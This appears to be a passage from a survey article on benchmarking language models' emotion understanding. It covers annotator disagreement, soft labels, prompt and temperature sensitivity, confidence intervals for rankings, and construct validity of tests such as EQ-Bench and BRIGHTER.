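A model can also estimate directly what share of annotators would say yes. Ni and colleagues compared this with drawing ten answers from each model, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tests covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and GoEmotions, which they turned into three yes-or-no questions about whether a comment contains a positive, a negative or an ambiguous emotion.

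Asking for the share gave smaller errors than sampling in 92.5 percent of the comparisons on randomly chosen items and 98.3 percent on contested items. Sampling was usually better only for predicting the majority's answer. The four models in the 2026 study may therefore have been able to predict human disagreement better than their 40 answers showed.

Ni and colleagues then tested whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary chat models, which answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step, with DeepSeek-R1 models. The R1 models are reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. The table shows the average error for contested GoEmotions comments, where an error of 0.25 means the predicted share was off by 25 percentage points. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the first three rows are averages over five model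 sizes.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, immediate answer | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models. The R1 models did worse than chat models that reasoned, but they beat chat models that answered immediately on positive and negative emotions. Across all datasets and prompts, R1 models won only 18 percent of the comparisons on contested items. Forcing them to think longer rarely helped.

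Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat model's responses took more account of differences between people. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly cause this difference, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

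The contested comments are an odd test, however, because the minority always made up between a third and a half of the annotators. A program that answered "50 percent" every time would never be off by more than 17 percentage points, which is a smaller error than any of the large models' averages in the table. The test therefore favors answers near 50 percent, and a model that gives more decisive answers scores worse even if it usually identifies which comments are contested.

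On the random items, where such a program would do badly, R1 models had smaller errors in 62 percent of the comparisons but were better at identifying which items divided people in only 40 percent. These results therefore don't show that reasoning generally makes models worse at predicting disagreement. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. Small models trained to predict the human shares beat the large ones on all the GoEmotions tests. For negative emotions in random comments, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.53 for DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned model, and 0.44 for the best large model. Along with the RoBERTa result, this is further evidence that training on a dataset's own annotations gives a model an advantage.

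### Hard labels for F1, soft labels for the spread

Most of this work assumes one answer per text or splits the task into a few questions. For multi-label data, Ohman and Koufakou proposed a framework in 2026 that gives each emotion its share of the votes. If two of three annotators see fear in a passage and one sees joy, the soft label is 0.67 for fear and 0.33 for joy. Blank entries don't count as votes. A second version also weights each vote according to the intensity the annotator reported.

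They score the predictions with cross-entropy:

**cross-entropy = −(p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q))**

Here p is the human share for an emotion and q is the model's probability. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect prediction doesn't score 0 unless the annotators were unanimous. If two-thirds of the annotators saw fear, a model that gives fear a probability of 67 percent scores 0.64, and one that gives it 95 percent scores 1.03.

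Ohman and Koufakou trained BERT on the Hemingway passages in three ways:

| Training labels | Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Soft | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Soft, weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

The model trained on hard labels had the highest F1, while the two trained on soft labels were closer to the spread of human answers. This is partly because each model did best when scored against the kind of label it was trained on. The rule for hard labels was also generous, marking an emotion as present if even one annotator chose it. To turn the soft-label models' probabilities into labels, Ohman and Koufakou had to count anything above 10 percent as a yes.

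The results come from a single training run on one novel, so the F1 difference of 0.009 between the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. Each passage had only two annotators on average, so many of the shares are 0, 50 or 100 percent.

The cross-entropy scores are also less impressive than they look. The two main annotators assigned an average of about 2.1 of the eight emotions to each passage they labelled. A program that ignored the text and gave every emotion a probability of 27 percent would therefore score roughly 0.58. By that estimate, the model trained on plain soft labels fitted the spread no better than this program, and the model trained on hard labels fitted it worse. The hard-label model could still pick out likely emotions, as its F1 shows, but it was far too confident about them.

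A larger comparison is more favourable to soft labels. Kurniawan and colleagues tried 14 training methods on six datasets and scored them with both hard and soft measures. Training on soft labels and treating each annotator's answer as a separate example, two of the simplest methods, did best in most cases. Hard labels can score higher on F1, as they did on the Hemingway text, but this isn't a general rule.

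### When one answer is enough, and what shares leave out

Some users need a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a helpline should phone somebody back, and F1 or recall measures how often that decision is right. The predicted share of readers who see an emotion can still help to set the cut-off. If missing a desperate person is much worse than making an unnecessary call, the helpline might phone anyone whose message at least a fifth of readers would find despairing. It would then need to test those decisions separately, because a low average divergence doesn't guarantee that the model identifies the desperate people.

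Scoring against a single answer is also better when the question has only one correct answer. If 40 percent of annotators chose "delight" for Susan's mother in the EmoBench scenario because they forgot that she doesn't know about the job offer, a model would have to make the same mistake in 40 percent of its answers to match the spread. A single answer is also better when the question is what the writer of a text felt, because disagreement among strangers doesn't show that the writer had mixed feelings.

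Even where several readings are reasonable, vote shares don't show which labels the same reader chose together. The first two cases from Öhman and colleagues described earlier have the same shares, two-thirds for fear and one-third for anticipation. A model that predicts them therefore gets the same score whether one reader saw both emotions or two readers disagreed.

Shares also don't show how intense readers find an emotion. If 60 percent of readers see fear in each of two texts, they may all find it mild in the first but divide between mild and extreme in the second. Averaging the intensity ratings can hide this disagreement, because a moderate average can come from readers who agree that the fear is moderate or from a mixture of zeros and high ratings.

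A benchmark could keep the combinations by treating "fear and anticipation" as a different answer from "fear". But 28 labels allow so many combinations that three to five annotators could rarely show which are common. Öhman and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's original labels and ratings under an anonymous identifier, with blanks kept separate from "no emotion". Researchers can then calculate whichever shares they need and check the individual answers when two different disagreements look the same.

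## How prompts, settings and chance change scores and rankings

To score a model on a benchmark, researchers have to word the question, decide how the model will generate its answer and write a program that finds the answer in the reply. Two research groups that make these choices differently can get different scores for the same model, and sometimes they rank different models first.

### Three ways to ask about anger

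Muhammad and colleagues tried three prompt wordings on BRIGHTER's English texts. The first asks whether a text "conveys the emotion of" anger and tells the model to think step by step. The second asks the model to analyze "the presence of" anger and explain briefly. The third asks whether anger "is present" and also requests a short explanation. The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for four of the models.

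| Model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.1 | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61.2 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 57.2 | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| Dolly-v2-12B | 36.5 | 42.3 | 44.5 |

Llama leads Mixtral by one point under the first prompt wording and by seven under the second, but trails by 1.5 under the third. Dolly scores eight points higher under the third wording than under the first, but comes last under every wording. Changing the wording may reverse a lead of one or two points, but not a lead of 20.

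The same wording may not always give the same score. The sample prompt for the main BRIGHTER tests uses the second wording, but DeepSeek scored 57.0 in those tests and 59.8 in this one. The tests may have differed in some other way, such as the number of solved examples.

Adding up to about four examples to the prompt raised scores. Beyond that, scores levelled off for every model except Qwen2.5-72B. Instructions in English usually worked better than instructions in the language of the text, especially for languages such as Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa. A low score with Emakhuwa instructions may therefore mean that the model misunderstood the task rather than the emotion. Qwen was an exception on Algerian Arabic, where it did better with instructions in Modern Standard Arabic.

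All five models date from early 2025 or earlier, and other tests of prompt wording for emotion tasks also used older models. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that changing "Predict" to "Select" in the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, from 44.5 to 41.1 percent. Listing the four possible emotions in a different order lowered it to 40.9 percent.

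Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested six prompts on models including GPT-4o-mini, using tweets with many or few features of African American Vernacular English. Five prompts gave F1 scores within 0.03 of a model's average, and the sixth, which used arrows to link each emotion to related ones, was 0.08 worse. The researchers had written 20 prompts and kept those that worked best with Llama 3.1, so scores would probably vary more across an ordinary set of prompts. Adding three solved examples made almost no difference, unlike in BRIGHTER, possibly because the instructions already listed several related feelings under most emotions.

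There seems to be no comparable wording test of emotion labels for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from other subjects. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that average accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four prompts. Emotion labels may be more sensitive to wording, because a model that knows a fact will give it however the question is phrased, but it could answer either yes or no when a text shows only a faint trace of fear.

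A prompt can also change the ranking by asking models to check their work. In EQ-Bench, a model rates a character's emotions, criticises its ratings and then revises them. Paech ran each model three times. On the first ratings, Synthia-70B, an open model tuned for role-play, averaged 55.1 and a version of GPT-4 averaged 53.7. After revision, GPT-4 led by 56.7 to 54.7. The official score is the higher of the first and revised scores, which slightly favours models whose scores vary a lot.

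### Temperature and repeated runs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often.

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of choosing the right emotion on every question in a multiple-choice test. It will score about 60 percent if we sample its answers, but 100 percent if we always take its most likely answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, since this can change the score itself.

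Temperature can also change a ranking. In the GoEmotions test reported in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was closer to the spread of human answers than Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, with a divergence of 0.624 compared with 0.636. At temperature 1, Llama was closer, at 0.568 compared with Haiku's 0.576. GPT-5.4-mini's divergence changed less than either model's, from 0.575 to 0.554.

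A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because small differences in how computers calculate can change which token ranks highest. Messing cites tests in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs. At a temperature of 0.01, Paech got revised scores of 36.9, 41.3 and 42.2 in three runs of Qwen-14B. One version of GPT-3.5 scored between 48.5 and 49.6 and another between 47.6 and 49.8, so a single run of each could have put either one ahead. On average, the standard deviation between runs was 2.9 percent of a model's score, or about 1.5 points for a model that scores 50.

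Scores on tests with an AI judge, such as EQ-Bench 3, can also vary with the choice of judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of general leaderboards, checked 15 expected rankings, each of two models. Twelve held in every repeat with the main judge, but only eight held under every change of judge. In Messing's study, several judges rated the safety of answers from models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in the average rating, while the wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

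### Why a rating moves more easily than a letter

Suppose a model gives "nervousness" an 80 percent probability in a multiple-choice question about Susan's mother. A slightly different prompt might lower this to 75 percent without changing the answer. But if the model has to rate Robert's annoyance from 0 to 10, it might give 6 a probability of 34 percent and 7 a probability of 33 percent, because the dialogue doesn't show which is right. A change of one percentage point could then change the answer.

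The rating changes more often than the letter, but each change affects the score less. Moving from 6 to 7 usually has a small effect, while a different letter can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Multiple-choice tests are also sensitive to small changes in format. Messing cites a study in which minor reorderings of the answer options moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

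More of these small shifts cancel out in a longer test, which is a good reason for EQ-Bench's growth from 60 to 171 questions. If the shifts are independent, the longer test has about 40 percent less noise. The extra questions don't help if a new prompt makes the model rate everything a point higher.

### One number or an average over all of them

Taking only the most likely rating discards the probabilities the model assigned to the other ratings. The table shows invented probabilities for the valence of two words on a scale from 1 to 9.

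| Word | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Most likely rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 0% | 0% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 5 | 5.85 |
| Queue | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 5 | 4.15 |

The most likely rating is 5 for both words, but the model assigns more probability to higher ratings for "picnic". To get the average, we multiply each rating by its probability and add up the results.

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, calculated both numbers for eight models, including GPT-4o, on thousands of English words that people had rated for valence, arousal, dominance and other qualities. The average generally matched the human ratings better.

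Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, but researchers can get a similar result by averaging several sampled answers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found that the average of five answers at temperature 1 correlated better with human word ratings than one answer at temperature 0. The improvement averaged 0.032 and appeared in all ten models and on all 14 rating scales.

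A model's answer probabilities are less useful when it reasons before answering. Once it has written that Robert is "about a 6", it will give nearly all the probability to 6, even if the probability was spread across several ratings at the start. Researchers would need to sample the whole reasoning several times to see how much the rating varies.

Averaging also tends to pull ratings away from the ends of the scale. If a model assigns a 70 percent probability to a rating of 9 and 30 percent to 8, the average is 8.7. This shift barely affects a correlation but can raise or lower the mean absolute error, so a fair comparison needs ratings computed the same way for every model.

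### Response bias

Some models give high ratings to almost everything, while others stay near the middle of the scale or favour its ends. This tendency, called response bias, can make two models appear to disagree about emotions when they only use the scale differently.

Kriegmair and Wulff tried to separate the two. Their ten models rated words from a list of more than 100,000, five times each, on scales including valence and arousal. With about 75 million ratings, they could split each one into parts:

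**rating = overall average + word + model bias + idiosyncrasy + noise**

The "word" part is what the models agree on, for example that "riot" is more exciting than "siesta". Bias is how far a model's ratings are above or below the other models' ratings overall. Idiosyncrasy is a model's consistent disagreement with the others about a particular word, and noise is the variation among its five answers.

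Suppose most models rate the arousal of "siesta", "meeting" and "riot" as 2, 5 and 8. A model that answers 3, 6 and 9 has a bias of one point. If it answers 2, 8 and 5 instead, it has no bias because its average rating matches the others', but unlike them it rates "meeting" above "riot".

Idiosyncrasy accounted for 4.8 percent of the variation in valence ratings, 22.6 percent in arousal ratings, and an average of 16.9 percent across all 14 scales. The same method attributed less than 0.04 percent of the variation to idiosyncrasy in simulated data that had none. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on other scales than from another model's. Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that the individual differences between models are real, and call them "machine individuality".

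However, their formula gives each model only one number for bias, so it can't capture a tendency to rate near the middle. A model that answers 4, 5 and 6 for the three words has the same average as the others, so the formula gives it zero bias and counts the differences of +2, 0 and −2 as idiosyncrasy, even though the model puts the words in the usual order. Some of the 22.6 percent for arousal could therefore come from models using a narrower or wider range of ratings. Adjusting each model's ratings for their spread before applying the formula would help show how much.

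The arousal prompt also reversed the usual scale, with 1 for excited and 9 for calm. If a model sometimes used the more common direction, the resulting errors could also look like individuality. For valence, the models separately rated how positive and how negative a word was, so the two percentages don't come from equivalent questions.

### Unreadable answers and refusals

A model might reply with a paragraph about the complexity of emotions when the scoring program is written to read "Answer: yes". A model may also refuse to discuss a text about suicide or abuse. The benchmark then needs a rule for the missing answer.

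As with EQ-Bench version 2, dropping missing answers gives a higher score than counting them as wrong. The higher score measures how well the model labels the texts it accepts, and the lower one measures how often a user gets a correct answer. A helpline would need the lower score, especially if the model refuses texts from its most desperate callers.

Dropping answers from the score means that each model is tested on a slightly different set of texts. If one model refuses the hardest texts and another attempts them, the first may rank higher because it avoided them. With yes-or-no labels, a scoring program may instead count any answer other than "yes" as "no". Refusing to label a text that expresses fear would then count as missing the fear, while refusing to label a text without fear would count as correct.

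Many researchers ask a model again when it gives an unusable answer. Paech raised the temperature by 0.15 after each unreadable reply, for up to about five attempts. Kriegmair and Wulff also reminded models of the scale when they gave a number outside it, and answered refusals by explaining the scientific purpose or asking the model to play a role. They excluded less than 3 percent of the ratings on each scale, too few to change most results. But with retries, some answers come from a different prompt or temperature, and a model that needs many retries is less reliable than its final score suggests.

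OpenAI's early models Curie and Ada gave too few readable answers to EQ-Bench's usual prompt, so Paech gave them a prompt without the steps for criticising and revising their ratings. He ranked their scores with those of the other models. He also compressed the open models to fit the available memory, which may have lowered their scores.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with identical prompts and settings, a model's score depends on which items are in the test. Miller treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set, such as all the tense dialogues that Paech could have used. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if we drew another sample:

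**standard error = spread of the item scores ÷ √(number of items)**

Suppose a model's scores on 171 items have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 20 ÷ √171, or about 1.5 points. If the average is 70, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 73.

When two models take separate tests of this kind, both scores are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. The scores must therefore differ by about 4 points before we can tell the models apart at the 95 percent level. With 60 items, they would have to differ by about 7 points.

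Two models usually answer the same items, so we can compare them more precisely by subtracting their scores item by item. Suppose Model A scores 90, 60, 75, 40 and 85 on five items, and Model B scores 86, 57, 70, 37 and 80. Model A's average is 4 points higher. If we treat the two sets of scores as unrelated, the standard error of that difference is 12.6 points, because some items are much harder than others. But Model A beats Model B by 3 to 5 points on every item, and if we use those item-by-item differences, the standard error of the average difference is only 0.4. A hard item lowers both models' scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of its difficulty.

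This is called a paired comparison. Its benefit depends on the correlation (r) between the two models' item scores:

**paired standard error = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))**

In the test with 171 items, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the difference we need from about 4 points to 3, and a correlation of 0.8 would lower it to about 2.

Averaging several answers per item also helps, by reducing the effect of random variation in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two models that each get about half the questions right, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a difference of 11 percentage points to tell them apart. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Emotion ratings may vary less from run to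 run than attempts to write a program, so the gain from averaging could be smaller.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but several questions about one text are not, and neither are many diary entries by one person. In Miller's example, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 when he ignored the shared passages and 1.34 when he accounted for them. The same correction would matter for SemEval-2026 Task 2, where each person wrote many entries.

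Macro-F1 and correlations aren't simple averages of item scores, so estimating the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores takes another method, such as the bootstrap. A program draws texts at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates both models' scores. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences between the two scores. If the texts come in groups, the program should draw whole groups.

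None of this accounts for the choice of prompt. Messing shows that when a test uses only one prompt wording, ordinary confidence intervals become more misleading as items are added, because the intervals shrink while the error from the prompt or judge stays the same. In two of his applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

In the BRIGHTER comparison, Llama leads Mixtral by an average of 2.2 points across the three prompt wordings, but differences in wording alone give that lead a standard error of about 2.5 points. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the data don't establish which model is better.

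### What a report needs to state

To let readers check a ranking, a report should print the full prompt, including any solved examples, and name the exact version of each model. It should give the temperature, the reasoning setting, the number of answers per item and the method for combining them. Next to the score, it should list the number of refusals and unreadable answers, and the score if all of them counted as wrong.

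Researchers who try several prompts should report all the results. Suppose a model's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who tries five prompts and publishes only the best result will gain about 2.3 points on average without improving the model.

A ranking should also give the paired difference between neighbouring models, with a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the two models should share a place. For example, a report could state that Model A scored 2.5 points higher than Model B on the same 171 items, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 4.4, and that it stayed ahead under four of five prompts. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations.

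Researchers can make scores and rankings easier to check by publishing every model's reply to every item. Readers could then compare any two models, apply a different rule for refusals or look for mistakes in the scoring program without paying to run the models again. They might also catch errors in the tables. Paech's paper lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 53.39 in one table and 60.73 in another, a difference larger than the gap between many of the ranked models.

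## Whether the scores measure emotion understanding

An emotion benchmark can give stable, carefully calculated scores and still measure something other than emotion understanding. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. There is no record of how well a model understands emotion, so researchers check construct validity indirectly, by testing whether the scores relate to other results as they should.

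*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies three checks from psychology to language models. Scores should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity) and predict an outcome outside the test, such as the model's behaviour in use (criterion validity). The first two should be considered together because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, two tests of one ability should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else.

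Emotion tests for people pass this check only narrowly. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave each of 467 people one of five established tests, a second emotional intelligence test and a vocabulary test. On average, scores on the five tests correlated 0.32 with the second emotion test and 0.24 with vocabulary. It would be unfair to expect a benchmark for models to separate emotion understanding from vocabulary perfectly.

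### EQ-Bench and general ability

In 2023, models' scores on EQ-Bench had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Paech, who created EQ-Bench, had expected a close match because most language models share a similar design and learn from similar text, although studies of people disagree about whether emotional and general intelligence go together. He concluded that rating the emotions in a tense dialogue takes general reasoning, so a short emotion test can stand in for a measure of broad intelligence.

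A critic could instead take the near-perfect correlation between MMLU and EQ-Bench scores as a sign that EQ-Bench may measure nothing specific to emotion.

Both readings depend on which models Paech compared. His tables give both scores for 16 models. The weakest, Oasst-Pythia-12B, scored 27 percent on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25 percent, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. Across a range this wide, almost any two tests will correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen. The correlations below are calculated from these scores.

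| EQ-Bench compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all models with both scores | 16 | 0.97 |
| MMLU, only models that scored 61 to 79 percent on it | 8 | 0.63 |
| Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 11 | 0.94 |
| SECEU | 9 | 0.22 |

If EQ-Bench scores followed MMLU scores as closely among the eight similar models as among all 16, the narrower range of scores alone would lower the correlation to about 0.82. The actual correlation is lower, but with only eight models its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, which includes 0.82.

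Llama-2-70B and OpenChat 3.5 had nearly the same MMLU scores, 63.0 and 64.3, but scored 51.6 and 37.1 on EQ-Bench. Scores vary far too little between runs to explain that gap, so EQ-Bench measures something that MMLU does not. That could be emotion understanding, but it could also be skill at following a long prompt or using a rating scale.

The weak correlation with SECEU is a bigger problem for EQ-Bench than the strong one with MMLU. SECEU has a similar format and is also meant to test emotional understanding, yet the correlation across nine models is only 0.22 or 0.29, depending on which of two conflicting listings we use for two older OpenAI models. The nine models differed widely in strength, so a narrow range of ability can't explain the weak correlation. Paech blames flaws in SECEU. He may be right, but his evidence that EQ-Bench is the better test is its agreement with general benchmarks,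 which don't test emotion in particular.

Newer studies show that high correlations between benchmarks are normal. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks across 421 models, and every pair of benchmarks correlates positively. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between EQ-Bench and IFEval, a test of following instructions. If there are no ties, the two tests put 90 percent of model pairs in the same order.

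There seems to be no published correlation for EQ-Bench among recent models of similar strength. *BenchScope* (2026) shows how much a correlation can depend on which models are included. Scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, had a correlation of about 0.5 across a wide range of model sizes, but −0.64 in a selection of 188 models with a different mix of sizes.

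To settle the argument about EQ-Bench, researchers could compare models with equal general ability and check whether those with higher EQ-Bench scores also do better on other emotion tests.

### Whether the three formats rank models alike

If emotion labels, intensity scores and VAD ratings all measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order, but the little evidence available suggests they don't. On BRIGHTER's English texts, the rank correlation between five models' label and intensity scores is 0.1, because Llama and Qwen swap first and fourth place between the two rankings.

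*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* allows a similar comparison between labels and VAD ratings. For each GoEmotions label, the researchers correlated the share of annotators who chose it for a comment with the share of a model's answers that gave that label. Qwen3-8B had the highest average correlation across all 28 labels, at 0.32, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 0.30 and Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.27 each. (The paper's summary lists GPT-5.4-mini as the best, but Qwen's score is higher in the full table.) On EmoBank, Qwen had the lowest correlation of the four models on each of valence, arousal and dominance.

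The differences in label scores are small, and the texts were not the same, so the reversal may have little to do with the formats. Four or five models are also too few for this comparison. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models of varied ability when comparing benchmarks. Even with 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. A proper test would give at least 15 models the same texts in all three formats.

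If scores on the different formats were only weakly correlated, a high score on one would be poor evidence about the others, and "emotion understanding" would be too broad a name for any of them. The scores could still be useful, because naming an emotion and judging its strength may be separate skills, as the BRIGHTER results suggest.

### Explicit words

A model can often identify an emotion from a single word. In the GoEmotions test, models matched people best on gratitude and love, which writers tend to express directly. The correlations between the models' and the annotators' shares were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude but only 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, which usually depends on context. Those for approval were nearly as low.

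The researchers gave each label a transparency score to measure how openly texts express the emotion. They used a language-processing program to calculate how close the label's name is in meaning to the comments that carry it, then averaged that with the share of those comments that contain a word linked to the emotion in the EmoLex word list. Across the 28 labels, transparency had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how well the models matched people. The five most transparent emotions had an average match of 0.47, compared with 0.19 for the five least transparent.

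A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation between labels unexplained. The word-list measure alone had a correlation of only 0.28, which could be due to chance. It is also rough, because only six of the 28 labels are among EmoLex's eight emotions.

If annotators disagree more about realization than about gratitude, that may explain part of the pattern. Dividing each label's correlation by the highest correlation possible given the annotators' disagreement would show how much of the pattern remains.

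Relying on explicit words can be reasonable, since people also take "thank you so much" as a sign of gratitude. It fails when the words don't match the feeling, as in "Thanks for losing my suitcase."

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. Their FACET benchmark has separate items for openly expressed and hidden emotions, and a model must choose from a list of 62 emotions. In one item, Mary learns that her husband has been deleting messages from an ex-girlfriend. After he denies it, she says, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The reference answer is dissatisfaction or anger, although the only emotion word in the line is "happily".

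Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60 percent for open emotions and 47 percent for hidden ones in Chinese, and 51 and 29 percent in English. Hidden emotions are harder, but the models can't have relied on emotion words alone, because guessing from such a long list of options would rarely succeed. Giving the same items to people would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

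Another approach is to remove the explicit words, as Shu and colleagues did for EXPRESS, but some clues remained. In the post about the film role, where the hidden word is "afraid", the writer also says "now am scared". In another, the hidden words include "depressed", but the writer later mentions "my depression". A stricter version would hide every word related to the answer.

### Emotional intelligence tests made for people

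Schlegel and colleagues gave the five established tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original studies of the tests, and all six beat the human average on all five tests. The guessing scores in the table are calculated from the number of answer options.

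| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action in a difficult situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that fit a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts they would have in a situation at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
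| GECo Management | What they would do about someone else's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The models had their largest leads on the two GECo tests, 30 points on each. On these tests, people say what they themselves would think or do. In one GECo Regulation item, a boss complains about neglected work just after the test-taker has finished an important project. Two of the four possible thoughts are helpful, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are unhelpful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. Each helpful choice earns half a point, so picking two at random earns 50 percent on average.

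People scored only 56 percent, probably because many of them answered honestly about what they would think when annoyed with their boss. It seems less likely that they could barely tell helpful thoughts from unhelpful ones. A language model has no real boss to think about and can simply pick the most sensible options, so the human and model scores on this test may measure different things.

The size of the lead also depends on the comparison group. Schlegel and colleagues gave GECo Management to 97 new people, who averaged 54 percent, compared with 45 percent in the original group. Using the new average would reduce the models' lead on this test from 30 percentage points to 21.

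The answer keys may also favour models trained on psychology texts. The correct answers on STEU come from appraisal theory, and one item, whose intended answer is pride, reads almost like a definition: "By their own actions, a person reaches a goal they wanted to reach." A model could match this to a textbook description of pride without working out how a particular person would feel, though a psychology student could do the same.

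More generally, a test can be valid for people but not for models. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, explains that comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both. Researchers check this by fitting the same statistical model to people's and language models' answers and comparing the results, including how strongly each item depends on the underlying ability. If the results differ significantly, equal scores may not mean equal ability.

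Items that were easy for people tended to be easy for models too. Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of the models' answers that were correct. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the same cues in the text. However, an item with obviously wrong alternatives would be easier for any test-taker, whatever their method, so the correlation does not establish measurement invariance.

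*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a more practical standard, under which human tests are useful for models when the results match the models' behaviour. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions came across as warmer and more competent during conflicts at work, but a link between models' test results and their behaviour needs separate evidence.

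Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to regulate them, but they leave open whether AI can simulate sharing someone's feelings. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that on standardised psychological tests, models were strong at recognising feelings but scored significantly below people on affective empathy, or sharing feelings. If the tests don't measure the same thing in models as in people, both the high and the low scores are hard to interpret.

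### Memorised answers and scenes written by models

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training. Paech published EQ-Bench's questions and acknowledges that they could leak into training data and inflate scores. The EXPRESS posts appeared on Reddit between 2009 and 2024, so a model may have read them with the emotion words still in place. But GPT-4o restored the exact word only 31 percent of the time, so it can't have memorised many of the posts.

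The human tests offer a rough check for memorisation. The full item lists for STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online with the journal articles, while the GECo Regulation items are under copyright. The models scored 86 percent on GECo Regulation and 78 to 85 percent on the three public tests. If memorisation explained most of their success, we would expect higher scores on the public tests. This is weak evidence because copyrighted items can also end up in training data and the tests differ in difficulty.

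The same concern applies to published word ratings. Ogg and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings from ANEW, a word list published in 1999, but didn't test whether the model had memorised them. Two results suggest that it wasn't simply reproducing the list. ANEW gives both valence and arousal for every word, so a model reproducing it should match both equally well, but GPT-4o matched valence more closely. The model also came close to people's ratings of photographs, which would be harder to reproduce from memory. Partial memorisation could still have raised the scores for words. A better test would use new ratings of words that no published list contains.

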